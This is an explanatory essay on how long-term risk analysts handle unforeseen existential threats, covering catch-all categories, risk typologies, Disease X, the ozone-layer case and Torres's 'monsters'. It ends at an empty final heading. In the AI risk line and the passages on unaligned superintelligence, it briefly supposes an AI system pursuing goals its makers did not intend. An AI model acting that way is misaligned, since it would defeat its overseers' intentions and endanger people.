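# Unforeseen threats and singularity scenarios in long-term risk analysis

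## What an unforeseen risk is and what the analyst is asked to do

Long-term risk analysis is the study of events that could do lasting harm to humanity over a century or more. Analysts usually list threats, give each one a probability and add the probabilities to get a total. An unforeseen risk is a threat missing from the list because none of the analysts thought of it. A list made in 1900 would not have included nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2015) called such threats "monsters" in *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation* and suggested that a book on the subject written in 2100 might describe entirely different dangers from today's.

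Suppose a government office must report in 2026 the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2126 from each possible cause. Its draft lists natural hazards, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, AI, and "everything else". The staff have evidence about the named causes, though some of it is thin. For "everything else", they must either estimate the chance of threats they cannot describe or leave the entry blank, and they must defend their choice.

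### Existential risk, hazard and vulnerability

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore includes outcomes other than extinction, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers or a world government stable enough to stop progress for good. "Global catastrophic risk" is a wider term that generally covers any threat of severe worldwide harm, including harm from which humanity would recover. Bostrom classes even a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as recoverable, and therefore not existential.

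This definition partly determines what belongs on each line. Bostrom does not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential, however many people it killed, because humanity would keep its long-term potential. The office's nuclear line is therefore the chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that such a war ends in extinction or permanent collapse. The end date also needs a rule, because some losses could take centuries to play out after becoming unavoidable. The simplest rule is to date a catastrophe from the moment it becomes irreversible.

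A hazard is an event or process that can do harm, such as an asteroid on a collision course or a pathogen escaping from a laboratory. Vulnerability is whatever makes the people or systems it affects likely to suffer badly. Travel, the food trade and city life make the world more vulnerable to a new disease. If earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal and oil, a society trying to rebuild after a collapse is worse placed than they were. The office's five lines sort threats by hazard, so a weakness common to several hazards has no line of its own.

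### Probability, risk and uncertainty

"Probability" has at least two meanings. One is a frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body a kilometer or more across hits Earth about once every half a million years, or roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. The chance of extinction from an impact is lower, since he thinks that would probably take a body of 3 to 10 kilometers. The other meaning is a degree of belief, how strongly someone with the available evidence expects an event. Cold War estimates of the chance of nuclear war were of this second kind, because there was no series of past nuclear wars to count. Bostrom cites reports that President Kennedy put the chance of one between the United States and the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and that the mathematician John von Neumann thought it certain that the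 war would come and that everyone would die in it.

A risk can exist in one of these two senses and not in the other. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, so the frequency was zero. Bostrom still classes the test as having been an existential risk at the time, because the outcome had some subjective probability given what was known then, and people can only act on the knowledge they have.

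In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) made a related distinction that analysts still use. He used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, either by calculation or from past statistics, as with the hazards that insurers cover. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is almost unique. In his terms, most of what the office calls existential risk is uncertainty, and asteroid impacts come closest to being risk.

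Knight observed that people put numbers even on uncertainty they cannot measure, and he did not conclude that they should stop. They express an opinion as so many successes in so many trials and then feel toward it as they would toward any other probability. He thought that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a single isolated decision. It matters when cases can be pooled. An insurer with ten thousand houses can turn the chance of fire into a nearly fixed annual cost, but humanity has only one Earth and cannot pool its risk in this way. Knight noted that a sensible person never treats a single case as wholly isolated unless their whole fortune or life is at stake, and an existential catastrophe is the largest example of that exception.

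The office can therefore fill in all five lines only if it accepts degrees of belief as probabilities. But a number derived from crater counts then looks the same in a table as one that summarizes a hunch. Knight also held that even true uncertainties show some tendency toward regularity when grouped by almost any shared feature. An analyst who can find a group for threats that nobody can describe may therefore be able to estimate them, to a limited extent.

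### Known and unknown unknowns

A threat can be on the analyst's list and still be uncertain in Knight's sense. Nuclear war is a known unknown because the analyst has named it but is unsure of its probability or size. An unknown unknown is a threat that the analyst has not named and does not know is missing from the list. Knight touched on this when he added to his account of uncertainty, "for completeness", events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

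The phrase "unknown unknowns" came into common use among engineers. According to the OSD Historical Office's *Adapting to Flexible Response*, the official history of Pentagon weapons buying in the 1960s, Hudson Drake of the contractor North American Rockwell argued in a 1968 industry study that contractors could estimate the cost of the technical problems they were aware of with considerable precision, but not the cost of "unanticipated unknowns". On the C-5A transport aircraft, for instance, brakes of ordinary carbon or alloy steel proved inadequate, and engineers had to develop beryllium ones. Such surprises made it almost impossible to negotiate realistic target prices. Lighter (2011), in *unknown unknowns*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites a 1969 Senate hearing on defense spending where a speaker worried about the "unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" of engineering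 development. Engineers were by then shortening the phrase to "unk-unk".

Drake had an advantage that the office lacks, because every project in the industry's review had needed substantial technical revision during engineering development. A contractor could not predict what would go wrong on the next aircraft, but had good reason to expect that something would, and could in principle have set money aside based on the earlier projects.

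Engineers differed on which problems count as known. Drake counted a problem as known if a contractor could estimate its cost. E. D'Appolonia, a consulting engineer who gave evidence to a Canadian inquiry into uranium mining in 1979, used "known unknowns" for conditions that engineers can anticipate from experience but cannot quantify. D'Appolonia's usage is more helpful for existential risk, where hardly any threat meets Drake's standard. It also separates the question of whether the analyst has thought of a threat from the question of whether anyone can measure it.

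Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous on February 12, 2002, when a journalist asked him about reports that no direct link existed between Iraq's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld writes that he heard a version of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both served on a commission on ballistic missile threats. Some intelligence briefers had treated a lack of information about an activity as evidence that it was not happening, and had misjudged other countries' missiles as a result. Whatever one thinks of how Rumsfeld applied the point to Iraq, a risk office can easily repeat the briefers' mistake.

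Two years later the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, in *What Donald Rumsfeld Doesn't Know That He Knows About Torture*, complained that Rumsfeld had left out a fourth combination, the "unknown knowns", meaning beliefs and practices that people pretend not to know about. His example was Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers tortured detainees. The Red Cross had repeatedly sent the Pentagon reports of abuse in military prisons, and officials ignored them until the photographs reached the press. An office can also have unknown knowns, such as a danger that another department has documented or one that is too awkward to print. These end up under "everything else" although somebody could already name them, and finding them takes access and candor more than imagination.

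### Why "everything else" is not one more uncertain line

A catch-all is the entry in a risk list that covers every threat not named on it. Bostrom thought that his own list needed one, since "it would be foolish to be confident" that people had already imagined every significant risk. The usual tools for estimating risk need a specific threat to analyze, so an analyst can't treat the catch-all as a named entry with wider error bars.

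| Line | Mechanism to model | Record to count from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | Impacts, eruptions, natural disease | Craters, geological deposits, past epidemics |
| Nuclear war | Escalation between armed states, then blast and climatic effects | Crises and false alarms, but no all-out nuclear war |
| Engineered pandemics | Release and spread of a modified pathogen | Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, as partial stand-ins |
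| AI | A highly capable system pursuing a goal its makers did not intend | Smaller failures, as partial stand-ins |
| Everything else | None | None of its own |

An analyst who doubts an estimate of the risk from nuclear war can break it into steps (a crisis, a first use of nuclear weapons, escalation, the effect on the climate, the failure to recover) and argue about each one. Better evidence on any step improves the whole estimate. *Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2023) defines unknown unknowns as relevant future contingencies that lack a description beforehand, and without a description there are no steps to argue about. The analyst also cannot add the missing event to a simulation as one more random outcome, because a simulation draws only from outcomes its designer has specified.

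A reference class is a group of similar cases whose record gives a starting estimate. The named lines have reference classes of varying quality. The catch-all has none of its own, because its members may have nothing in common except that they are not on the list. An analyst can borrow a class, such as all the dangers people discovered during the past century or all the centuries humanity has survived. Each choice brings assumptions, and the answer may depend more on the choice than on the data.

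The catch-all also lacks an agreed boundary. Bostrom's list has one entry for "something unforeseen" and another for physics disasters, such as a particle accelerator experiment that destroys the planet. He says the physics disasters he describes are only examples of a general case, because physicists keep discovering strange phenomena and there may be more realistic ways for things to go wrong. A fatal experiment of a type nobody has imagined would therefore fit either entry. The office has the same difficulty with AI. Two analysts who agree about the world in every respect could still report different numbers, because one counts a machine-caused catastrophe that happens by a route no one has proposed under AI and the other counts it under "everything else".

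The office's list is also short. It omits climate change and a permanent totalitarian regime, so both fall under "everything else" even though many people have studied them. Listing climate change separately would lower the figure for "everything else" without making anyone safer. That figure therefore means little unless the list appears with it.

### Leaving the line out

Bostrom describes a "direct way" to estimate humanity's prospects: give each specific failure mode a probability, add these up and subtract the sum from one. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the office's named lines and *r* is the catch-all, then

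chance of no existential catastrophe by 2126 = 1 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *r*).

The addition is valid as long as the office counts each possible catastrophe under exactly one line. Suppose, for illustration, that the named lines add up to 10 percent. An office that stops there reports a 90 percent chance of getting through the century, which is correct only if *r* is zero. If *r* is 5 percent, the chance is 85 percent. For any *r* above zero, the office has reported an upper limit as if it were an estimate.

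Leaving the line for all other causes blank has the same effect as entering zero once the estimates are used. The office can soundly say that these four causes carry a 10 percent chance between them and express no view on the rest. But a treasury that compares existential risk with other calls on public money needs a total, and it will use the 10 percent because it has no other. If ministers then divide a budget in proportion to the lines, the blank line gets nothing. Both calculations treat the missing number as zero, and the assumption isn't visible in either result.

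The office should give its readers an argument for the value of *r* it uses, or state explicitly that it has no such argument and that the total is therefore incomplete. Setting *r* to zero implies that the list of risks is complete, which nobody is in a position to claim. But a figure of 5 percent with no reasoning behind it could mislead ministers just as badly in the other direction, and a small value might turn out to be right.

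### The singularity and the order of work

The technological singularity is hard to place in this scheme because writers use the term for at least three things: an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve machines at an accelerating rate; a prediction horizon, beyond which present models of the future fail; and a finite-time singularity, a date at which the value of some equation, such as one fitted to past growth, becomes infinite. An intelligence explosion could go on the AI line as a named threat, but a prediction horizon before 2126 would cast doubt on the figures for all five lines.

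The office's staff first decide what each line covers and where borderline threats go, because an estimate is meaningless until they have. Next they search for threats missing from the list and move each one they find from "everything else" to a line where somebody can study it. Estimating what remains makes sense only after this search. They then correct the estimates, for the named lines as well as the catch-all, to allow for the chance that the reasoning behind them is wrong. They record each result with its basis, so that readers can tell counts from guesses and successors can revise either. Finally, the government has to act, quite possibly before anyone has produced a figure for "everything else" that the office would defend.

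## Where existing risk typologies put unforeseen threats

A risk typology sorts threats into classes. The office's draft sorts them by cause, but other analysts sort by outcome, by the system a threat would damage, or by the kind of uncertainty involved. The choice affects where an unforeseen threat falls and whether anyone is responsible for it.

### A catch-all for each kind of outcome

Bostrom sorts existential risks by their outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people survive but never become what he calls posthuman, with much greater physical and mental capacities and much longer lives. In a "shriek", a posthuman world arrives but realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything people value.

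All four lists include an entry for "something unforeseen". It is seventh among the 11 bangs, which Bostrom ordered by rough probability as a starting point for discussion. He therefore thought an unforeseen cause was less likely to end humanity than nuclear war or an engineered pathogen, but more likely than natural disease, an asteroid or runaway global warming. The entry comes last in the other three lists. Bostrom says he ordered those by probability too, though he may simply have put the catch-all entry at the end.

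Bostrom included the catch-all because he expected future science and technology to reveal new ways of destroying the world, and he restricted it to hazards that nobody has foreseen. He left solar flares, supernovae and supervolcanoes out of his bangs because he thought them too unlikely to destroy humanity, and they cannot go in the catch-all because they have been foreseen. The typology therefore has no category for a hazard that the analyst considers and rejects, which matters if the analyst was wrong to reject it. Thirteen years later, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) listed supervolcanoes among its twelve risks. Bostrom did not follow his own rule strictly, either. He added a footnote to the catch-all among the shrieks about a war between humans and robots of roughly human ability, a scenario he thought extremely improbable but which films had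 made familiar.

Sorting risks by outcome lets an analyst cover every possibility without knowing any causes, because humanity either dies out, survives with its potential intact, or survives without it. The four classes come close to covering everything, but slow extinction fits them badly. If some chemical gradually left everyone infertile, extinction would take about a century, which is too slow for a bang. It would not be a crunch, since nobody would survive, or a whimper, since no posthuman civilization would have existed.

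The drawback is that an outcome class does not identify where a threat will come from, so no ministry or profession is the obvious one to deal with it. Bostrom proposes guarding against physics disasters with a public watchdog that could order a review of hazardous experiments before they go ahead. Such a body might catch a dangerous experiment of a type nobody had imagined, because it would know which laboratories to watch. He has no comparable proposal for "something unforeseen", only measures that should help against many threats at once, such as international cooperation and more research on existential risk. An office that adopted his classification would also have to estimate four catch-alls instead of one, with no more evidence than before.

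### A catch-all as one cause among others

Pamlin and Armstrong list "Unknown Consequences" among the twelve risks in their report for the Global Challenges Foundation. They define it as the unknown unknowns among global catastrophic challenges. They also describe it as a combination of risks that look extremely unlikely individually but could together make up a significant part of the total risk.

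Those two descriptions cover different things. The possibilities on the report's list include a single pollutant making the human race sterile, a particle collider creating a black hole that swallows the Earth, computer games becoming so addictive that large numbers of people die rather than stop playing, experiments raising animals to human intelligence, and signals sent into space attracting a deadly attack. However odd, these are all known unknowns, because somebody has thought of them. Only the last question on the list, about risks that people cannot yet conceive of, concerns Torres's monsters.

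The claim that small risks add up holds for the odd but named threats. A hundred independent threats, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, would have a combined chance of about 1 percent. An analyst could list them, argue about each one and add the results. Nobody can make such a list for the monsters, so a single figure for "Unknown Consequences" would combine that sum with a number nobody can check.

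Pamlin and Armstrong expect many readers to find their examples ridiculous. They reply that many of today's risks would have sounded ridiculous to people in the past. If that pattern continues, some real future risks sound ridiculous now, so absurdity is a poor guide to how serious a risk is. This is a good reason not to dismiss a suggestion just because it sounds absurd, but it doesn't make absurd threats probable. People in the past also feared many ridiculous things that never happened, and nobody has counted how many absurd-sounding dangers turned out to be real. The office can use the argument to decide what to examine more closely, but not to raise the figure for "everything else".

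Giving unknown risks their own heading led the two authors to suggest sensors and surveillance that could detect unusual dangers early, proper risk assessment in fields where such dangers might arise, and general preparations for survival and rebuilding. The report also reviews relevant events from 2013 for each risk. For unknown risks, these include a paper on how survivors could recover from any global catastrophe, which found no published research on the subject, and a plan by large companies in the Philippines to form a joint disaster-response body.

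The authors note that most of these measures would also help against known risks. That makes them easier to justify, but it also means unforeseen threats are a further reason for plans that the other eleven risks already support. Preparing to rebuild also does not help against a threat that leaves no survivors.

Pamlin and Armstrong put the heading among "emerging risks", next to synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI, which may also mislead readers by suggesting that surprises come from new technology. A natural process nobody has noticed, or a hidden effect of a product people have used for decades, would fit poorly in that group.

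Their twelve risks don't form a complete list with a remainder at the end, either. They left out some threats, such as tsunamis and chemical pollution, because the impact seemed too limited, and others, such as nearby gamma-ray bursts, because nobody could do anything about them. The second rule makes sense in a report meant to promote action, but it would make the total in the office's table too low, because threats that nobody can prevent still count toward it.

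In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord has separate lines in his table for "unforeseen" and "other" anthropogenic (human-caused) risks. The "other" line covers dangers that people have described but that have no line of their own. If the office did the same, climate change and permanent totalitarian rule would move from "everything else" to a line for other named threats, and the figure for monsters would no longer depend on how many familiar dangers the staff listed separately.

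The split requires the analyst to make a second difficult estimate, and Ord's two figures were of similar size, about 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks and 1 in 50 for other risks over the next century. The boundary can also be unclear, as when a chemist has described a danger in an obscure journal that the office's staff haven't read. The staff would need a rule, and the simplest is to count a threat as unforeseen until they have read a description of it themselves. Ord gives no separate estimate for unforeseen natural risks because he uses the length of time humanity has already survived to set an upper limit on all natural risks combined.

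### Sorting by what would be damaged

Some schemes have no catch-all category because they begin with the things people depend on. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes each scenario by the critical system that breaks down, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit either. In the paper's example, a large asteroid strikes because nobody has the technology to deflect it. The impact raises dust, winds carry it around the globe, and the loss of sunlight ruins the food supply.

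A critical system is anything whose disturbance beyond some limit could seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The 2024 reprint of the paper shows seven groups, ranging from physical and biogeochemical conditions, through cells, organs and whole organisms, to ecosystems and the technology-based systems that supply food and health care. The mechanisms of spread fall into three groups: natural processes that already cover the globe, such as air and ocean currents; networks people have built, such as air travel; and replicators, which include viruses, computer worms and even ideas that encourage people to pass them on.

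Avin and colleagues placed eight familiar scenarios on a grid of systems and spread mechanisms. Three of them, asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war, could cause mass starvation in the same way, by darkening the sky. A way of producing food without sunlight would help after any of these, and just as much if the darkness had a cause nobody had thought of. Planners could therefore prepare for some unforeseen threats without describing them or giving them a probability.

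The group also proposes looking for unknown unknowns in parts of the grid that researchers have neglected, but admits that even a complete search would not rule out surprises. An empty cell may mean that no threat works in that way, or only that nobody has looked.

The grid takes a lot of work to fill in. Avin and colleagues left the third part, failures of prevention, out of their table because it splits every scenario into many smaller ones. For example, a pandemic that begins because a country spent too little on monitoring animal diseases is a different policy problem from one that begins with a laboratory leak. The probabilities in the grid also cannot be added into a total, because nuclear war appears in several cells and would be counted several times. The office would have to keep its list of causes as well.

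Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, approach the subject from law and policy and borrow a formula from the study of disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

Exposure is the contact between a hazard and a vulnerability. An earthquake endangers a city only if the city stands in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions can fail in a quake of that strength. The formula has no units, so nobody can calculate anything from it, but it expresses the useful idea that a society can lower its risk from many hazards by reducing its vulnerability, and some of those may be hazards it has never heard of.

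They divide vulnerabilities into four kinds:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come from being what humans are, such as creatures that constantly need food, water and air.
- Passive vulnerabilities come from a failure to act. The lack of a defense against asteroids is one.
- Active vulnerabilities come from careless action, such as building power grids that are centralized and all alike.
- Intentional vulnerabilities are weaknesses that somebody keeps on purpose, as when an intelligence service finds a flaw in vital software and saves it for a future attack.

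Exposures divide along similar lines, with a further distinction between exposure of society and exposure of nature.

Unforeseen threats enter this scheme in two places. Liu and colleagues treat the ontological vulnerabilities as a residual class and doubt that anyone will ever discover more than a fraction of them. They also count institutions' "unwillingness to know" as a passive vulnerability, which appears when nobody will fund open-ended research into unknown unknowns. This second category is more useful because an office cannot describe an unforeseen threat, but it can find out who in government is responsible for looking for missing threats and how much money they have. If nobody has that job and there is no money for it, a minister could fix that specific weakness this year.

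Liu and colleagues also argue that the hazard need not be spectacular. Studies of past civilizations suggest that a small shock can bring down an already fragile society, and that some collapses were slow and had many interacting causes. If a global collapse happened this way, a search for dramatic new hazards would miss it. The historical cases give only partial support, though, because those collapses were regional and people elsewhere carried on. Liu and colleagues suggest that today's connected world could fail as a whole, but they do not show that the failure would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe has to be.

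Their classes overlap even more than the cells of the Cambridge grid. For instance, misaligned AI appears as an intentional vulnerability, and AI appears again among the exposures. The authors accept that the added complexity makes it harder to plan a response and that repairing one weakness may create another. The scheme also doesn't help much with a hazard so large that nothing could withstand it, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth uninhabitable. They agree that the only useful step in such cases is to deal with the hazard itself.

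### Sorting by the kind of uncertainty

In a 2002 article in *Risk Analysis*, the social scientists Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn sorted risks into six classes, mainly by how much people know about their probability and damage. They named the classes after figures and objects from Greek myth.

| Class | State of knowledge | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Low probability and very great damage, both fairly well understood | Nuclear power plants, large dams |
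| Cyclops | Damage well understood, probability uncertain | Earthquakes |
| Pythia | Probability and damage both uncertain | Release of genetically modified organisms |
| Pandora's Box | Both uncertain, with effects that would be widespread, lasting and hard to reverse | Long-lived organic pollutants |
| Cassandra | Both high and fairly well understood, but the harm comes after a long delay | Climate change |
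| Medusa | Both low in the judgment of experts, but the public is alarmed | Electromagnetic fields |

None of the six classes covers threats that nobody has imagined. Pandora's Box comes closest, because an analyst can put a substance there based on its properties, before anyone has shown that it does harm. If a substance lasts for decades, spreads everywhere and cannot be recalled, people who discover that releasing it was a mistake will be unable to correct it. Klinke and Renn recommend precaution for this class, such as limiting releases and looking for substitutes. The scheme therefore gives a reason to act when the agent is known but its effect is not.

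Many persistent and widespread substances are harmless, and restricting those as a precaution would remove useful products without making anyone safer. The class also does not help with a threat whose agent does not exist yet. Since the scheme covers local dangers as well as global ones, the office would still have to work out which entries could be existential.

International discussions of risk have also begun to sort threats by their traits. According to the blog post *What could go wrong?*, one recent report on hazards that might escalate into catastrophe stresses traits such as high uncertainty, technological origins and the capacity to bypass established response mechanisms. A threat nobody has named may well have these traits, but an analyst can check for them only after somebody has proposed that threat as a candidate.

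### Disease X and national risk registers

In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X" to its list of diseases in urgent need of research. The other entries were known diseases, such as Ebola and Lassa fever. Disease X stands for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill. The WHO included it to encourage research that would be useful against many pathogens, such as vaccine methods that developers can quickly adapt to a new target. In 2024 scientists working with the WHO recommended organizing research around whole families of viruses and bacteria.

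Researchers can prepare for Disease X because it is a catch-all for a single field. They do not know which pathogen will come, but they know that doctors will have to diagnose it, hospitals will have to stop it spreading and people will want a vaccine. The office has no comparable knowledge of what "everything else" contains.

Covid-19 offers some support for this approach. Vaccine developers moved quickly in 2020 partly because they had already studied other coronaviruses. But SARS and MERS, two named diseases, had prompted that work, so the example supports preparing for families of related threats more than it supports using the label.

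Other departments could copy the idea by adding a line for an unknown industrial chemical or an unknown failure of computer networks. Each line would move some threats out of the general remainder and assign them to people who know the field. But a table full of these lines could look complete even though they cover only surprises that resemble something familiar, and nobody knows what share of all possible surprises those are.

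National risk registers generally have no entry for unforeseen threats. The 2023 edition of Britain's National Risk Register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which officials score for likelihood and impact over the next few years. Officials cannot score a threat without a scenario, so it cannot enter the register. But British planners also prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as a long power cut, which gives some protection against unlisted causes. A 2022 US law required the government to assess global catastrophic risks. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, then produced a 2024 assessment of six named hazards, including nuclear war, AI and supervolcanoes.

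These registers suit their purpose, because a ministry planning for the next few years gains little from an entry for unforeseen threats. Most of what will happen in that time is familiar. The unfamiliar share is likely to be larger over a century, but an office that copies the format of a national register for long-term analysis will also have no entry for unforeseen threats.

### The test of the ozone layer

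Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930. Buyers valued them because they were not poisonous, did not burn and hardly reacted with anything. That stability also lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland first described the danger in 1974. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production.

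If an earlier version of the office had written its assessment in 1960, when CFCs were widely used and nobody suspected they were harmful, each design would have treated them differently.

| Design | Place for CFC damage in 1960 | Action that place could have prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | "Something unforeseen" | Nothing specific |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | "Unknown Consequences" | General preparation for disasters |
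| Ord | Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | Nothing specific |
| Avin and colleagues | Ozone as a critical system, with air as the means of spread | Regular measurement of the ozone layer |
| Liu and colleagues | Dependence on the ozone layer, and no body to check new chemicals | Creation of such a body |
| Klinke and Renn | Pandora's Box | Limits on release and a search for substitutes |
| A "Chemical X" line, on the model of Disease X | An unknown chemical hazard | Standing capacity to test new compounds |
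| National risk register | None | None |

All the general catch-all categories could have included the threat from CFCs, but none would have helped anyone identify it. An analyst using Pamlin and Armstrong's report in 1960 might even have discarded the threat, because refrigerant gases could have been classed as chemical pollution, which the report leaves out on the grounds that such pollution has limited impact.

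Schemes that begin with what people depend on would have done better, because scientists understood the vulnerability long before they found the hazard. By the 1930s they knew that ozone in the upper atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light. An office that listed the ozone layer as a critical system would have had a reason to keep measuring it, even without a known threat. British scientists had measured ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s as part of general atmospheric research, and this long record let their successors discover the damage there.

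However, Avin and colleagues had the benefit of hindsight. They built partly on research into planetary boundaries, the limits within which the Earth's natural systems stay stable, and that research includes the ozone layer at least partly because CFCs had damaged it. An analyst listing critical systems in 1960 might have left out the ozone layer.

The Pandora's Box category would have identified the threat from CFCs only if somebody had thought to apply it to them. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory. This was evidence that the gases lasted and spread, but he still concluded that they posed no conceivable hazard. A rule requiring a review of every long-lived gas would not have depended on his judgment, though chemists would also have had to examine many harmless gases.

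The ozone layer was also an easier case than the threats the office has most reason to fear. Bostrom cites its thinning as an example of a global risk that humanity can endure, and he thinks imperfectly enforced rules may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals. The damage built up over decades, which left time to develop a theory, measure the loss and negotiate a treaty. A faster threat might not leave time for any of these steps, and the safeguards that would have detected CFCs early would then be much less useful than those that restrict a substance or an experiment in advance.

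The office can combine these designs. It can keep its list of causes, the only one of these arrangements that yields a total, and divide "everything else" into other named threats and unforeseen ones, as Ord does. The staff can also keep a separate list of the systems people depend on, naming who monitors each one. That list needs no probabilities, so the same threat can appear in it several times.

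## Sorting unforeseen threats by why they are unforeseen

An office that lists unforeseen threats on a separate line would still be grouping dangers that are missing from its list for different reasons. Toxicologists might already know about one of them, and the office could learn of it with a few phone calls. Another might depend on physics that nobody has worked out, so no amount of consultation would reveal it. Torres, who called unforeseen threats "monsters", sorted them both by where they come from and by who is unable to see them.

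### Where monsters come from

Torres names four sources:

- Unintended consequences are harmful effects that nobody planned and nobody tried to prevent.
- Undiscovered natural phenomena could include events so rare that nobody has observed one.
- Technologies that nobody has conceived of yet could create new dangers through deliberate misuse.
- Known risks could combine to do harm that none of them would do alone.

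The main example of an unintended consequence is the car. By the end of the 1800s, horses were covering the streets of large cities with manure, and the flies it attracted spread typhoid. Torres takes this history from Eric Morris, a professor of city planning, who writes that the first urban planning conference was scheduled to last ten days, but delegates gave up on the problem after three. Cars then replaced the horses, and many people welcomed them as good for the environment. But their engines burned fossil fuel and released carbon dioxide, which made cars a major source of global warming.

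Torres says that nobody foresaw this because climate science had not yet developed the necessary theories, but that is not quite right. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) quotes a passage in which Ord traces the idea of human-caused warming back to 1896, although it began to win support only in the 1960s. An office writing in 1910 could have found the idea in print but would probably have dismissed it. For anyone who read the scientific journals, warming was more a neglected threat than a monster, though the number of cars there would be was harder to foresee.

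People compared the car with the horse, so they had little reason to ask what hundreds of millions of cars would release. The office can ask the same question about any popular remedy. It would have been worth asking about CFCs, which replaced poisonous refrigerants. According to *Engineering Existential Risks*, chemical engineers both caused the ozone problem and solved it by designing a substitute. Carbon dioxide is harder to replace because burning fossil fuel always produces it.

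Torres also expects the unintended consequences of technology to become more devastating in proportion to its power. A few bad cases can't establish that, since an analyst would also have to count the powerful technologies whose side effects stayed small.

### Who is unable to see them

Some threats are unknown only to a particular person. Torres imagines a Mr. Earle who ignores the news and drives into a hurricane that meteorologists had predicted. The office can deal with threats like this without any new scientific discovery, by asking other departments, reading outside its own field and paying outsiders to review its list.

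Other threats are unknown to present science. Torres (2016), in *A New Doomsday Argument*, imagines a dangerous experiment that is six years away, while "Theory X", which would reveal the danger, is ten years away. Torres concludes that society should speed up science so that the theory arrives in time. But if all of science moved twice as fast, the experiment would still come first, in three years, and the theory in five. The office would do better to fund research specifically into the hazards of new technology, or to slow down the experiments. Slowing them would delay many that are harmless, probably most of them, because nobody knows which ones are dangerous.

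Finally, some threats may be unknowable to the human mind. Torres compares humanity to a dog in Hiroshima in August 1945, which could never have understood what a nuclear weapon was. Humans could not find such threats by searching for them, so Torres suggests building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that might understand them. Torres also discusses these threats in the book *The End* (2016).

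That remedy is itself risky. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century at about 1 in 10, three times his figure for all unforeseen human-caused risks. By his estimates, a superintelligence that removed only the unforeseen risks would add more risk than it removed, though a safe one might also reduce many of the risks he names.

The office can't divide its figure between undiscovered and unknowable threats, because it would have to understand a threat to know which kind it was. It can search as though every unidentified threat were discoverable, and rely on general preparations such as food stores for those it never finds.

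### Possible now or only later

Dickens separates unknown risks that are already possible from those that will become possible only with future technology. Nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, was once an unknown risk that was already possible. The United States had nuclear weapons in 1945, but scientists did not identify nuclear winter until the early 1980s.

The distinction affects when the office should act. Suppose it estimates a 5 percent risk from unforeseen threats by 2126. If all of that risk comes from things that are already possible, at a steady rate, about half of it falls before 2076. If it all comes from technologies that will arrive after 2076, none of it does, and ministers could reasonably save some of the money for later. Dickens suggests a long-term fund that would invest its money and spend it once the probability of catastrophe was high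 enough. Such a fund would be little use against a threat that appeared and struck within a few months.

Dickens thinks that searching harder for sources of risk could reveal threats that are already possible, but probably not those that depend on future technology. One reader objected that this kind of thinking had helped identify the risks from AI and nanotechnology in advance. This is a good objection for technologies a few decades away, but it is weaker over a century because, as Ord points out, scientists in 1930 would have missed nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI.

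Dickens also sees a trend in Ord's estimates, in which more recently discovered risks tend to look larger, so the next discoveries could be worse still. Ord gives asteroids and comets a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, nuclear war 1 in 1,000 and engineered pandemics 1 in 30, with AI highest of all. However, the trend is based on one person's judgments rather than on observed events. Dickens considers whether new risks look large only because people know little about them, just as somebody who knew nothing about the history of asteroid impacts might put that risk far too high. He doesn't find this explanation convincing, because modern technology has no precedent and the superpowers came close to nuclear war more than once. Even so, he is no more than 50 percent confident in his main argument.

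### Whether the limits of the mind should raise the estimate

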